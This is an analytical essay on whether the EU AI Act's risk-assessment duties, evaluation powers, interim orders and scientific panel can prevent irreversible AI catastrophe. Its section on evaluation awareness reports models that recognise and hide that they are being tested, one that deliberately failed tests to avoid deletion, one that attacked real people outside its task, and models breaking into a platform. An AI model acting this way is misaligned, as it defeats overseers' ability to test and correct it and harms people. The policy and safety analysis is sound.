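# Fines, evaluations and licences: can the EU's AI Act prevent irreversible AI catastrophe?

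## Irreversible harm, and rules that act before or after it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in June 2024. It covers AI products, such as software that sorts job applications, and the large models on which many of those products run. Its strictest rules for models apply to a small group of the most capable ones, which might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or escape their operators' control. Companies may sell even these models in the EU without anyone's permission, but they must assess and reduce the risks beforehand. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to investigate and fine companies that fail to do so.

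For most kinds of harm, a company that breaks a duty pays a fine, the people it injured may sue, and the prospect of both gives it a reason to take care. But no fine or damages could make up for a harm that ends or cripples the society that would collect the money. It is therefore an open question whether duties, inspections and fines suit the worst risks from AI, or whether the most capable models need prior approval, as nuclear plants and new medicines do.

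Ex ante control means a rule or decision that applies before the risky act, such as a licence or a duty to assess risk before release. Ex post enforcement means investigation, correction or punishment after a company has released a product, broken a duty or done harm.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

Irreversible harm is harm that no later payment, repair or recall can undo. Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming, where a secondary forest may grow back that looks much the same but has a different ecology. With AI, irreversibility can arise from the harm itself, as with a death, or from the release of the model. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model)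 for download, it cannot get the copies back.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes the classic argument for caution in such cases, using the example of developing wild land that nobody could later restore. If people will learn more about the land's value over time, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still choose to develop or preserve it once they know more. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

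In an example with invented numbers, a company has finished a model and plans to publish the weights. The model is worth 10 to society in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 75 in each period, 150 in all, because nobody can recall the copies. Testing during the first period will show whether the model is dangerous.

If the company must publish now or never, it should publish. The benefits are 20 and the expected loss is 15 (a tenth of 150), so publishing is worth 5, against 0 for never publishing. But the company could also wait one period. Society then goes without the first period's benefit of 10, and the company publishes in the second period only if the tests turn out well, which happens nine times in ten. Waiting is therefore worth 9 on average, 4 more than publishing now, and this difference is the quasi-option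 value. The calculation uses plain expected values and assumes no special dislike of risk.

Now suppose that the company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it once the tests come in. Nine times in ten, society gains the full 20. One time in ten, it gains 10 and loses 75 before the model is withdrawn. The average is 11.5, so immediate release is now better than waiting, which is worth 9. But if the whole loss of 150 falls in the first period, withdrawal comes too late to help. Release is then worth 5 again, and waiting is better. A power to withdraw a product can therefore replace waiting when harm builds up slowly, but it is a poor substitute when the harm arrives all at once.

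The argument needs a source of information that does not depend on going ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that knowledge about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. In the first version of the example, if only wide use would reveal the danger, waiting a period and then publishing without new information is worth 2.5, half of what publishing at once is worth. Some faults in AI models probably show up only in wide use, but testers can look for others in advance, such as knowledge useful for making weapons.

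Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but so is the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science. Similarly, delaying an AI model could delay a treatment it might have helped to find, and patients could die in the meantime.

The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of value right. The same is true of the example above. If the chance of danger is 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, release is worth 18.5 and waiting 9.9, and waiting becomes the better choice again only if the total loss exceeds 1,010. For an ordinary product, that would probably be enough to justify release. But the loss from a harm that might destroy a society has no obvious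 ceiling, so the answer depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well.

### When to regulate and when to rely on liability

All of this concerns what would be best for society, but a company weighs its own gains and losses. The law has to give it a reason to count everyone else's, either by making injurers pay after an accident or by setting safety rules that apply beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared these two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Which is better depends on four conditions.

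One factor is who knows more about the risk. If companies understand their activity better than officials do, liability has the advantage because it lets the companies choose the precautions. AI developers know more about their own models than any authority does. But governments hold secret information about weapons that a company needs to judge whether its model's answers are dangerous, and developers themselves cannot fully predict what a new model will do.

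Another is whether the injurer can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability deters it no more from a harm ten times its assets than from a harm equal to them. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. The term usually describes small firms with few assets, but even the richest company is judgment-proof for a society-wide harm.

Liability also weakens if whoever caused the harm can avoid being sued. Victims may be scattered, the harm may surface years later or, in the extreme case, there may be no working court. The cause may also be impossible to trace. If a criminal planned an attack using an AI model, textbooks and several other tools, a court would struggle to say how much the model contributed.

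The last condition is what each system costs to run. Courts cost money only when someone has suffered harm and sues, while a regulator has to supervise every firm every year, including the careful ones. This normally favours liability, but less so for the most advanced AI, since only a handful of companies build it, though the losses from delay can still be large.

Shavell concluded that liability is appropriate for the typical private accident, and that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Shavell (1984) then showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither method alone reduces risk properly, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. Using both together is generally better.

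For AI catastrophe, the conditions on payment and escape are strong reasons to have rules that apply before harm. The condition on knowledge is a reason for caution about which rules to choose, because an authority that understands the models less well than their makers may approve a dangerous one or block a harmless one. The reasons for acting early are therefore not enough to justify licences. A legislature could instead order companies to assess their models themselves and punish those that do it badly, which is roughly what the EU chose.

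### The Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. *Recital 110*, part of the statement of reasons that precedes the Act's binding articles, lists the dangers legislators had in mind, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves. The largest scale it mentions is a chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community, but the list is open-ended and could cover worse harms.

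The Act uses computing power to help officials identify these models before anyone has tested them. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's current text, presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but companies plan their computing power in advance, so they know early on that a model will cross it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and must adjust the threshold as technology changes.

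The provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market, must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but it must show this. It does not have to wait for a reply to the notification before continuing with training or release.

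Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the four main duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. And it must protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and intrusion. These duties also apply to providers of open-weight models once a model counts as a systemic risk.

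It is less clear how early the duties begin. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, meaning when the provider first makes it available in the EU in the course of business. But Article 55 refers to risks that stem from development, and the Commission interprets the duties to notify and to manage risk as already applying during the development of models intended for the market. It is therefore quite uncertain whether the duties apply to a model that a company builds but never intends to sell.

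### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a company could read words like "assess and mitigate" in many ways. The detail sits in a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turns the duties into a timetable. A provider that follows it has to do the following:

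| When | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Notifies the Commission, as the Act itself requires |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Confirms its safety framework, and gives the AI Office access within five business days |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable |
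| By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Gives the AI Office a report on the model and its risks |
| After release | Reports serious incidents, monitors use, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |

In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, and compares the result with limits it has set itself in advance, allowing a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. One safeguard in the Code is to open the model to vetted users first and widen access gradually. This partly answers Hanemann's point about learning, because a provider can discover some faults from limited use while it can still pull back.

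Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A provider has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which could be long after the event.

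Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign. A provider that does not sign must still meet every duty in Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission may take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

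### Three dates

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them for the first year, and according to its *General FAQ*, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test models, order safeguards, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines, but it describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The EU AI Act's *Article 111* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Newer models have been subject to the duties from the start.

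### Duties before release, but no approval

No one outside the company has to agree to the release at any point in this sequence. Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but the signatory writes the criteria, applies them and decides whether the risks meet them. It must justify all this to the AI Office in a report, which may arrive on the day the model goes on sale or, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, up to three weeks later. In the second case, the AI Office gets a shorter interim report first. If officials find the reasoning weak, the model will often already be in use.

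That is very different from a licence, an official permission without which an activity or sale is illegal. A product that needs a licence stays off the market until the licensing authority approves it, whereas a model can go on sale without any action by the AI Office.

Even so, some of the Act's rules apply before any harm occurs. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, advised clients that providers must evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, although their own staff may do the testing. A provider that skips this step breaks the law on the day of release, and the Commission can fine it without waiting for harm, which is an advantage over liability. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the whole law as a set of ex ante controls in proportion to risk, which accept that some risk will remain after reasonable precautions.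 His analysis mostly concerns AI products such as medical devices and credit scoring, where society can tolerate an occasional failure and learn from it. Accepting that remaining risk is harder to defend when a single failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The Act therefore sits between a licensing system and a system of punishment after the fact. How well that position suits irreversible harm depends on details that differ from one power to the next, and the same is true of the licensing systems that people hold up as alternatives. Four questions bring those details out:

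1. When can the authority act: before the risky step, or only after a release, a breach or an injury?
2. Who must prove what: does the company have to show that its product is safe enough, or does the authority have to show that it is dangerous?
3. What lies beyond the authority's reach, such as models that a company uses only internally, or copies that strangers have already downloaded?
4. What does a mistake cost in either direction, when the authority lets a dangerous product through or holds back a useful one?

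## The power to evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model

When the AI Office doubts a company's assessment of its own model, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow it to request information, test the model and, in the most serious cases, have the Commission take the model off the EU market. In July 2026, the Commission used a separate regulation on procedure to add an urgent order that could stop a company from releasing a model at all.

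| Power | Legal source | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Article 91 | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model | Article 92 | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate; the AI Office has consulted the AI Board |
| Request safeguards | Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
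| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order urgent interim measures | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act |

### Questions first, then tests

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information they need to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for errors. The first formal requests date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

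A company cannot hand over the results of a test it never ran, and officials who read only its own reports learn only about the risks it considered. The European Commission's *Article 92* therefore lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly or appoint independent experts to do so.

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, or if a systemic risk needs investigating. On the second ground, the AI Office does not have to suspect a breach, which matters because a company could follow every rule and still build a dangerous model. A formal warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation, but the Act's wording does not require a warning first. In every case the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but it does not need the Board's consent.

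Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models already on sale. Providers often send their notification well before release, so the AI Office could in principle start testing early. But the article does not require the provider to wait for the results, so the provider can release the model during testing unless the Commission takes a further step.

### What the Commission can ask a company to do

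The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the available measures, with some odd gaps. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and appointing an EU representative, but the list omits the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can fine a company for a poor risk assessment, but it can request specific safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

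Restriction, withdrawal and recall carry no such condition, so the most drastic measures have the fewest written requirements. The Act's wording does not require the Commission to use its powers in a fixed order, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence that escalates from documents to evaluations to measures, and legislators may well have pictured it that way. This flexibility is useful for harm that cannot be undone. If a serious incident had already exposed a danger, the Commission could request withdrawal without spending months on an evaluation, though the general principle of proportionality in EU law would oblige it to consider milder steps.

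A provider that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine. On 11 September 2026 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). However, the Commission cannot turn a model off itself and depends on the company to do so.

Under all three articles, the AI Office may hold formal talks with the provider, called a "structured dialogue", before taking any of these steps. Talks before an evaluation can cover the company's internal testing and safeguards. In talks about measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can avoid a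 formal finding that it broke the rules by promising to change its behaviour.

Commitments are attractive when speed matters, and the company probably knows better than officials which safeguards will work on its model. But that knowledge also lets it propose the safeguards that burden it least. Christoph warns that if the first talks end in vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Commission can reopen a closed fining case if a company breaks its commitments, if the requested measures prove ineffective, if the information was misleading or if the risk changes significantly. This power is a reasonable protection against a bad settlement if someone notices the problem before the harm occurs.

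### Access to the model's insides

How much an evaluation can find depends on what the evaluators can access. Article 92 mentions source code and access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send a model questions and receive its answers. It otherwise refers only to "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, gives the details.

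Article 2 of that regulation allows evaluators to access the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. They may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model. Their access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. Each decision must specify the access and the deadline, and can set a minimum speed and capacity so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

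Evaluators can learn much more with access to a model's weights than through an API. An evaluator using an API sees roughly what a customer sees, including any filters the company has placed around the model. With the weights, the evaluator can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and so learn what someone who stole it could make it do. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal workings for signs of knowledge that does not appear in its answers.

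The Commission may require the provider to disable logging, the automatic record of who did what on the system, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a company could read the test questions in its logs, it could train its next model to pass the test. But companies also use logs to detect intruders. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected to this power in the draft. The association, which represents computer, communications and internet firms, argued that the power conflicts with the Act's duty to protect systemic-risk models against theft and intrusion. It proposed controlled test environments that keep the logs running. That seems a sensible default when evaluators have access to weights, since a leak during a safety test could itself cause irreversible harm.

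CCIA Europe also called the access "clearly disproportionate" and wanted the Commission to use APIs first and deeper access only as a last resort. The final text requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" but sets no such order. This is probably right for the most dangerous models, because a company's filters can hide the abilities that evaluators need to measure.

Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, previous evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months. None of these automatically rules the expert out. An automatic ban would be simpler, but few people can test these models, and many of them have presumably worked with the companies that build them. The Commission can choose experts through an open call or appoint members of the scientific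 panel directly. CCIA Europe saw a conflict of interest in appointing panel members, because the panel can also issue the alert that leads to an evaluation.

Some objections to the draft seem to have had an effect. CCIA Europe complained that providers could not formally object to an expert, and the final text lets them submit reasoned observations. The draft gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings in a fining case, as the law firm CMS noted in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and the Commission settled on 21 days.

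CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes a July 2026 amendment that lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises when it supervises certain AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. If a company sells a chatbot built on its own model, officials could inspect the company because of the chatbot and learn something about the model, but this is an indirect way to examine the model, which matters most.

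### An urgent order to keep a model off the market

The steps described so far take time, but Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission act quickly. Before it opens a fining case, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping the model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

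Suppose a provider has notified the Commission of a new model, and its safety plans include no test of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The AI Office could treat the omission as a prima facie breach, and the Commission could forbid the release until the provider has run the test. Such a delay would be the legal counterpart of waiting one period in the earlier example, where testing before publication was worth more than publishing at once.

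Article 5(3) is the nearest thing in the system to an advance veto, but the most important difference from a licence is that the model goes on sale if officials do nothing. Officials have to notice the problem, decide that it is urgent and find evidence of a breach, whereas an applicant for a licence has to persuade the authority. Article 5(3) also does not apply if the company has met all its duties and the model is still dangerous. In practice, though, the duty to mitigate systemic risks is so broad that officials could often argue that a model's danger is evidence of a breach.

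Noticing a problem in time is the harder part. Until the company's full risk report arrives, which may be after release, the AI Office has only the notification, the general safety framework and any information it has requested. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on a model about to be released. An order issued a week after release could still prevent most of the harm if the model stays on the company's servers, but even a day may be too late if anyone can download the weights.

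### Does the Act allow it?

The Commission can use an implementing regulation only to work out the details of powers already in the Act, not to give itself new ones. It adopted this regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and fining cases. An interim measure is not an evaluation, and under Article 5(3) of the regulation it comes before the fining case begins. The introductory recitals explain the rules on access, experts, hearings and time limits but do not mention interim measures.

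CCIA Europe argued that the clause exceeds the Act and should be deleted. It said that the Act and the EU's general market surveillance rules allow such measures only against AI systems. If the clause stayed, the association wanted it to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and to give the provider a right to be heard. The Commission kept the clause and added neither requirement.

One fair reply, which the recitals do not offer, is that Article 93 already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model without first proving an infringement. One can read Article 5(3) as a fast procedure for using that power, with an extra condition. The Act also seems to provide for urgent action against model providers. Article 94, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), gives these providers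 the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Article 18 gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

This largely answers the complaint about hearings, because Article 18 applies whether or not Article 5(3) repeats it. The two provisions also describe urgency in very similar words, so the drafters probably had Article 18 in mind. But Article 18 only protects companies when an authority uses an existing power. It does not create that power, so the case for Article 5(3) depends mainly on Article 93.

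The Commission's legal case for acting against a model already on sale is fairly strong, since Article 93 names withdrawal as one of the available measures. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to argue that its power to "restrict the making available on the market" includes preventing the first release. That reading is plausible but less certain, and a company that lost a launch worth billions would have a strong reason to challenge it in court. A challenge does not automatically suspend an EU decision, so the order could still delay the release while the case was heard.

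The power is in doubt for unreleased models, where it would do the most good. Before release, there are no copies to track down and no customers who depend on the model, so a mistaken order would only cause a delay. After release, CCIA Europe points out, a measure against one model could disrupt a broad range of products built on it. A hospital or a bank might lose a tool overnight because of a suspicion that later proved wrong. If legislators want to rely on interim measures against irreversible harm, the simplest fix is to write the power into the Act itself and state that it covers unreleased models.

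### What a withdrawal order cannot reach

A withdrawal order binds only the provider, so it cannot remove copies that other people have already downloaded. CCIA Europe made a similar point when it warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. The association was objecting to the power, but the same problem is also a reason to check such models before anyone publishes them.

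Theft of a model's weights creates the same problem. The provider's duty to guard its model can do a great deal to prevent theft, but once a criminal group or a foreign state has the weights, an order to the original developer does not limit what the thief can do.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, because it exempts research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover them. She says the question matters in practice because, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found that a model for internal research had the broadest confirmed role.

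Even if Andrš is right about the law, withdrawal is the wrong tool for a model that was never on the market. A request for safeguards would fit better. The Commission might, for example, ask the company to disconnect the model from the internet while it works. But the Commission can make that request only after an evaluation, and officials would have to learn that the model exists.

The Commission's power over models is also limited to the EU market. The Act's rule on scope, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers foreign companies for the models they place on that market, but the Commission cannot stop them from serving customers in Brazil or the United States. Many of the dangers the Act is meant to address cross borders. If someone in another country used a model to design a dangerous virus, Europeans could catch the virus even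 if no European could buy the model.

Still, the threat of losing a market of about 450 million people gives companies a strong commercial reason to comply. In a hypothetical case where a company earns a fifth of its revenue from European customers of a single model, a year without them would cost it up to 20 per cent of annual revenue, while the Act caps fines at 3 per cent in most cases. The company would save money by fixing the model even if the repair cost several times the largest fine. It might also show officials its evidence before release to avoid an interruption. If it sells the same version everywhere, people outside Europe would benefit too.

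Market pressure works less well if the company can sell a safer version in Europe and leave the original on sale elsewhere. It also fails if the company expects to lose more by falling behind its rivals than by leaving the EU. And because market pressure only changes what a company does next, it can't stop a model that has already escaped the company's control. A withdrawal order is therefore much more effective as a threat than in an emergency.

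### When a model suspects a test

Even if the AI Office gets everything it asks for, what it learns depends on whether the model behaves in a test as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from those tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One problem for evaluators is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested.

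A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not act on that suspicion, and Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. For Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being in a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much less to trust the good results.

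Earlier experiments suggest that models' awareness of being tested makes them look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Models also do not always reveal that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites British tests in which Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

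A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken an evaluation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models when they do not recognise it and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever they do. The test catches only 8 per cent of them, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to about 9 per cent, so the test is hardly worth running. This is close to the worst case, and real evaluators run many tests, but repetition helps only if some of the tests are realistic enough that the model does not recognise them.

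Bad behaviour in a test is much more informative than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident during a UK AISI security test in which a model attacked real people unconnected to its task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reruns, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

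Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards only if it has a serious and substantiated concern. A model that hides its faults during tests will raise no such concern, and under the Act the lack of evidence favours the company. If the company instead had to show that its model was safe, the same weak tests would count against it. That would be safer, but it might also keep harmless models off the market indefinitely, because their makers could not prove much with those tests either.

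Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that models' awareness of being tested becomes harder to detect as they grow more capable, since they will probably also get better at hiding it. This is the best argument for the deep access in Regulation 2026/1755. Evaluators who have the weights and can change the system's state can try to suppress this awareness and compare the model's behaviour with and without it. They have little chance of doing that through an API. Tests of dangerous knowledge are less affected than tests of intentions, because a correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge. However, IAPS describes a model that worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed in order to avoid deletion.

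### Who would do the work

Evaluations of this kind need specialists. According to official numbers that Pisonero Hernández reported in mid-2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluation.

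Christoph considered the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and thought the pool of qualified outside evaluators was even smaller. He cited the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the 40 in the safety unit, because supervision also includes documentation, copyright and other duties. It still suggests that the EU would need several times its present capacity to use these powers routinely.

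The July 2026 amendment increased the AI Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, though the Commission must entrust the tests to outside bodies. EU law therefore requires advance approval for certain AI products, but not for the most capable models on which they may run.

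Whether the AI Office can cope depends on its speed as well as its staff numbers. A team of 40 could probably examine one or two models thoroughly, and only a few companies build frontier models. But those companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic's Mythos went from version 5 in July 2026 to version 5.2 in November, so a six-month evaluation could produce findings about a model the company had already replaced.

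## Warnings from the scientific panel

The AI Office cannot examine every new model closely, so it needs to know which to look at first. Under the Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts helps it. If the panel suspects that a model is dangerous, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning that gives the panel's reasons. The AI Office must then decide whether to act.

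### Who sits on the panel

The Commission appointed all 60 members of the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Other members include Bengio and Samwald, who helped write the Code of Practice's safety chapter, and Hobbhahn, who reported that models behave worse when they do not suspect a test.

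The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members must publish their interests and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains that an earlier draft barred experts with any conflict of interest, but the final text requires only independence from providers. The stricter rule would probably have excluded some of the people who know AI models best.

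### From suspicion to decision

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

The second ground is useful for models not yet classed as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses one candidate, a biological model that meets many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model is ambiguous for models that work with biology instead of human language. The panel could use an alert to raise that question with the Commission, which can designate a model as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The largest models are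 usually in the class already, so only the first ground matters for them.

An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. A simple majority of the members must approve it, which means 31 of 60.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel replies, and the two weeks run from then.
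5. The AI Office either starts to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, after informing the AI Board, or closes the alert. If it acts, three panel members advise on the measures.

The required majority is of all members, so an expert's absence has the same effect as a no vote. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this effect, since the regulation allows a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object count as agreeing. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid.

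An alert does not stop a release or take a model off sale. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers in response but does not have to. Recital 163 is worded more strongly, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals are not binding.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) that the draft rules set no deadlines for the AI Office's answers and did not make its decisions public. The Commission added the two-week limits, but the final list of documents to publish does not mention alerts or the AI Office's responses to them. The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but not when it closes an alert. An advisory body has little influence if it can't make its advice public, and under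 these rules officials could dismiss a warning without anyone outside knowing.

### What the panel can find out

Most of the evidence about a model is held by the company that built it, and the panel has to ask the European Commission to demand it. The request comes from a rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a task, and under the Commission's regulation one third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must first authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account, and can refuse.

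If the company does hand over the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) may see it, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can deny even them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. These limits are sensible for information that could help someone misuse a model. But an alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would have to rely on their colleagues' account of evidence they are not allowed to read.

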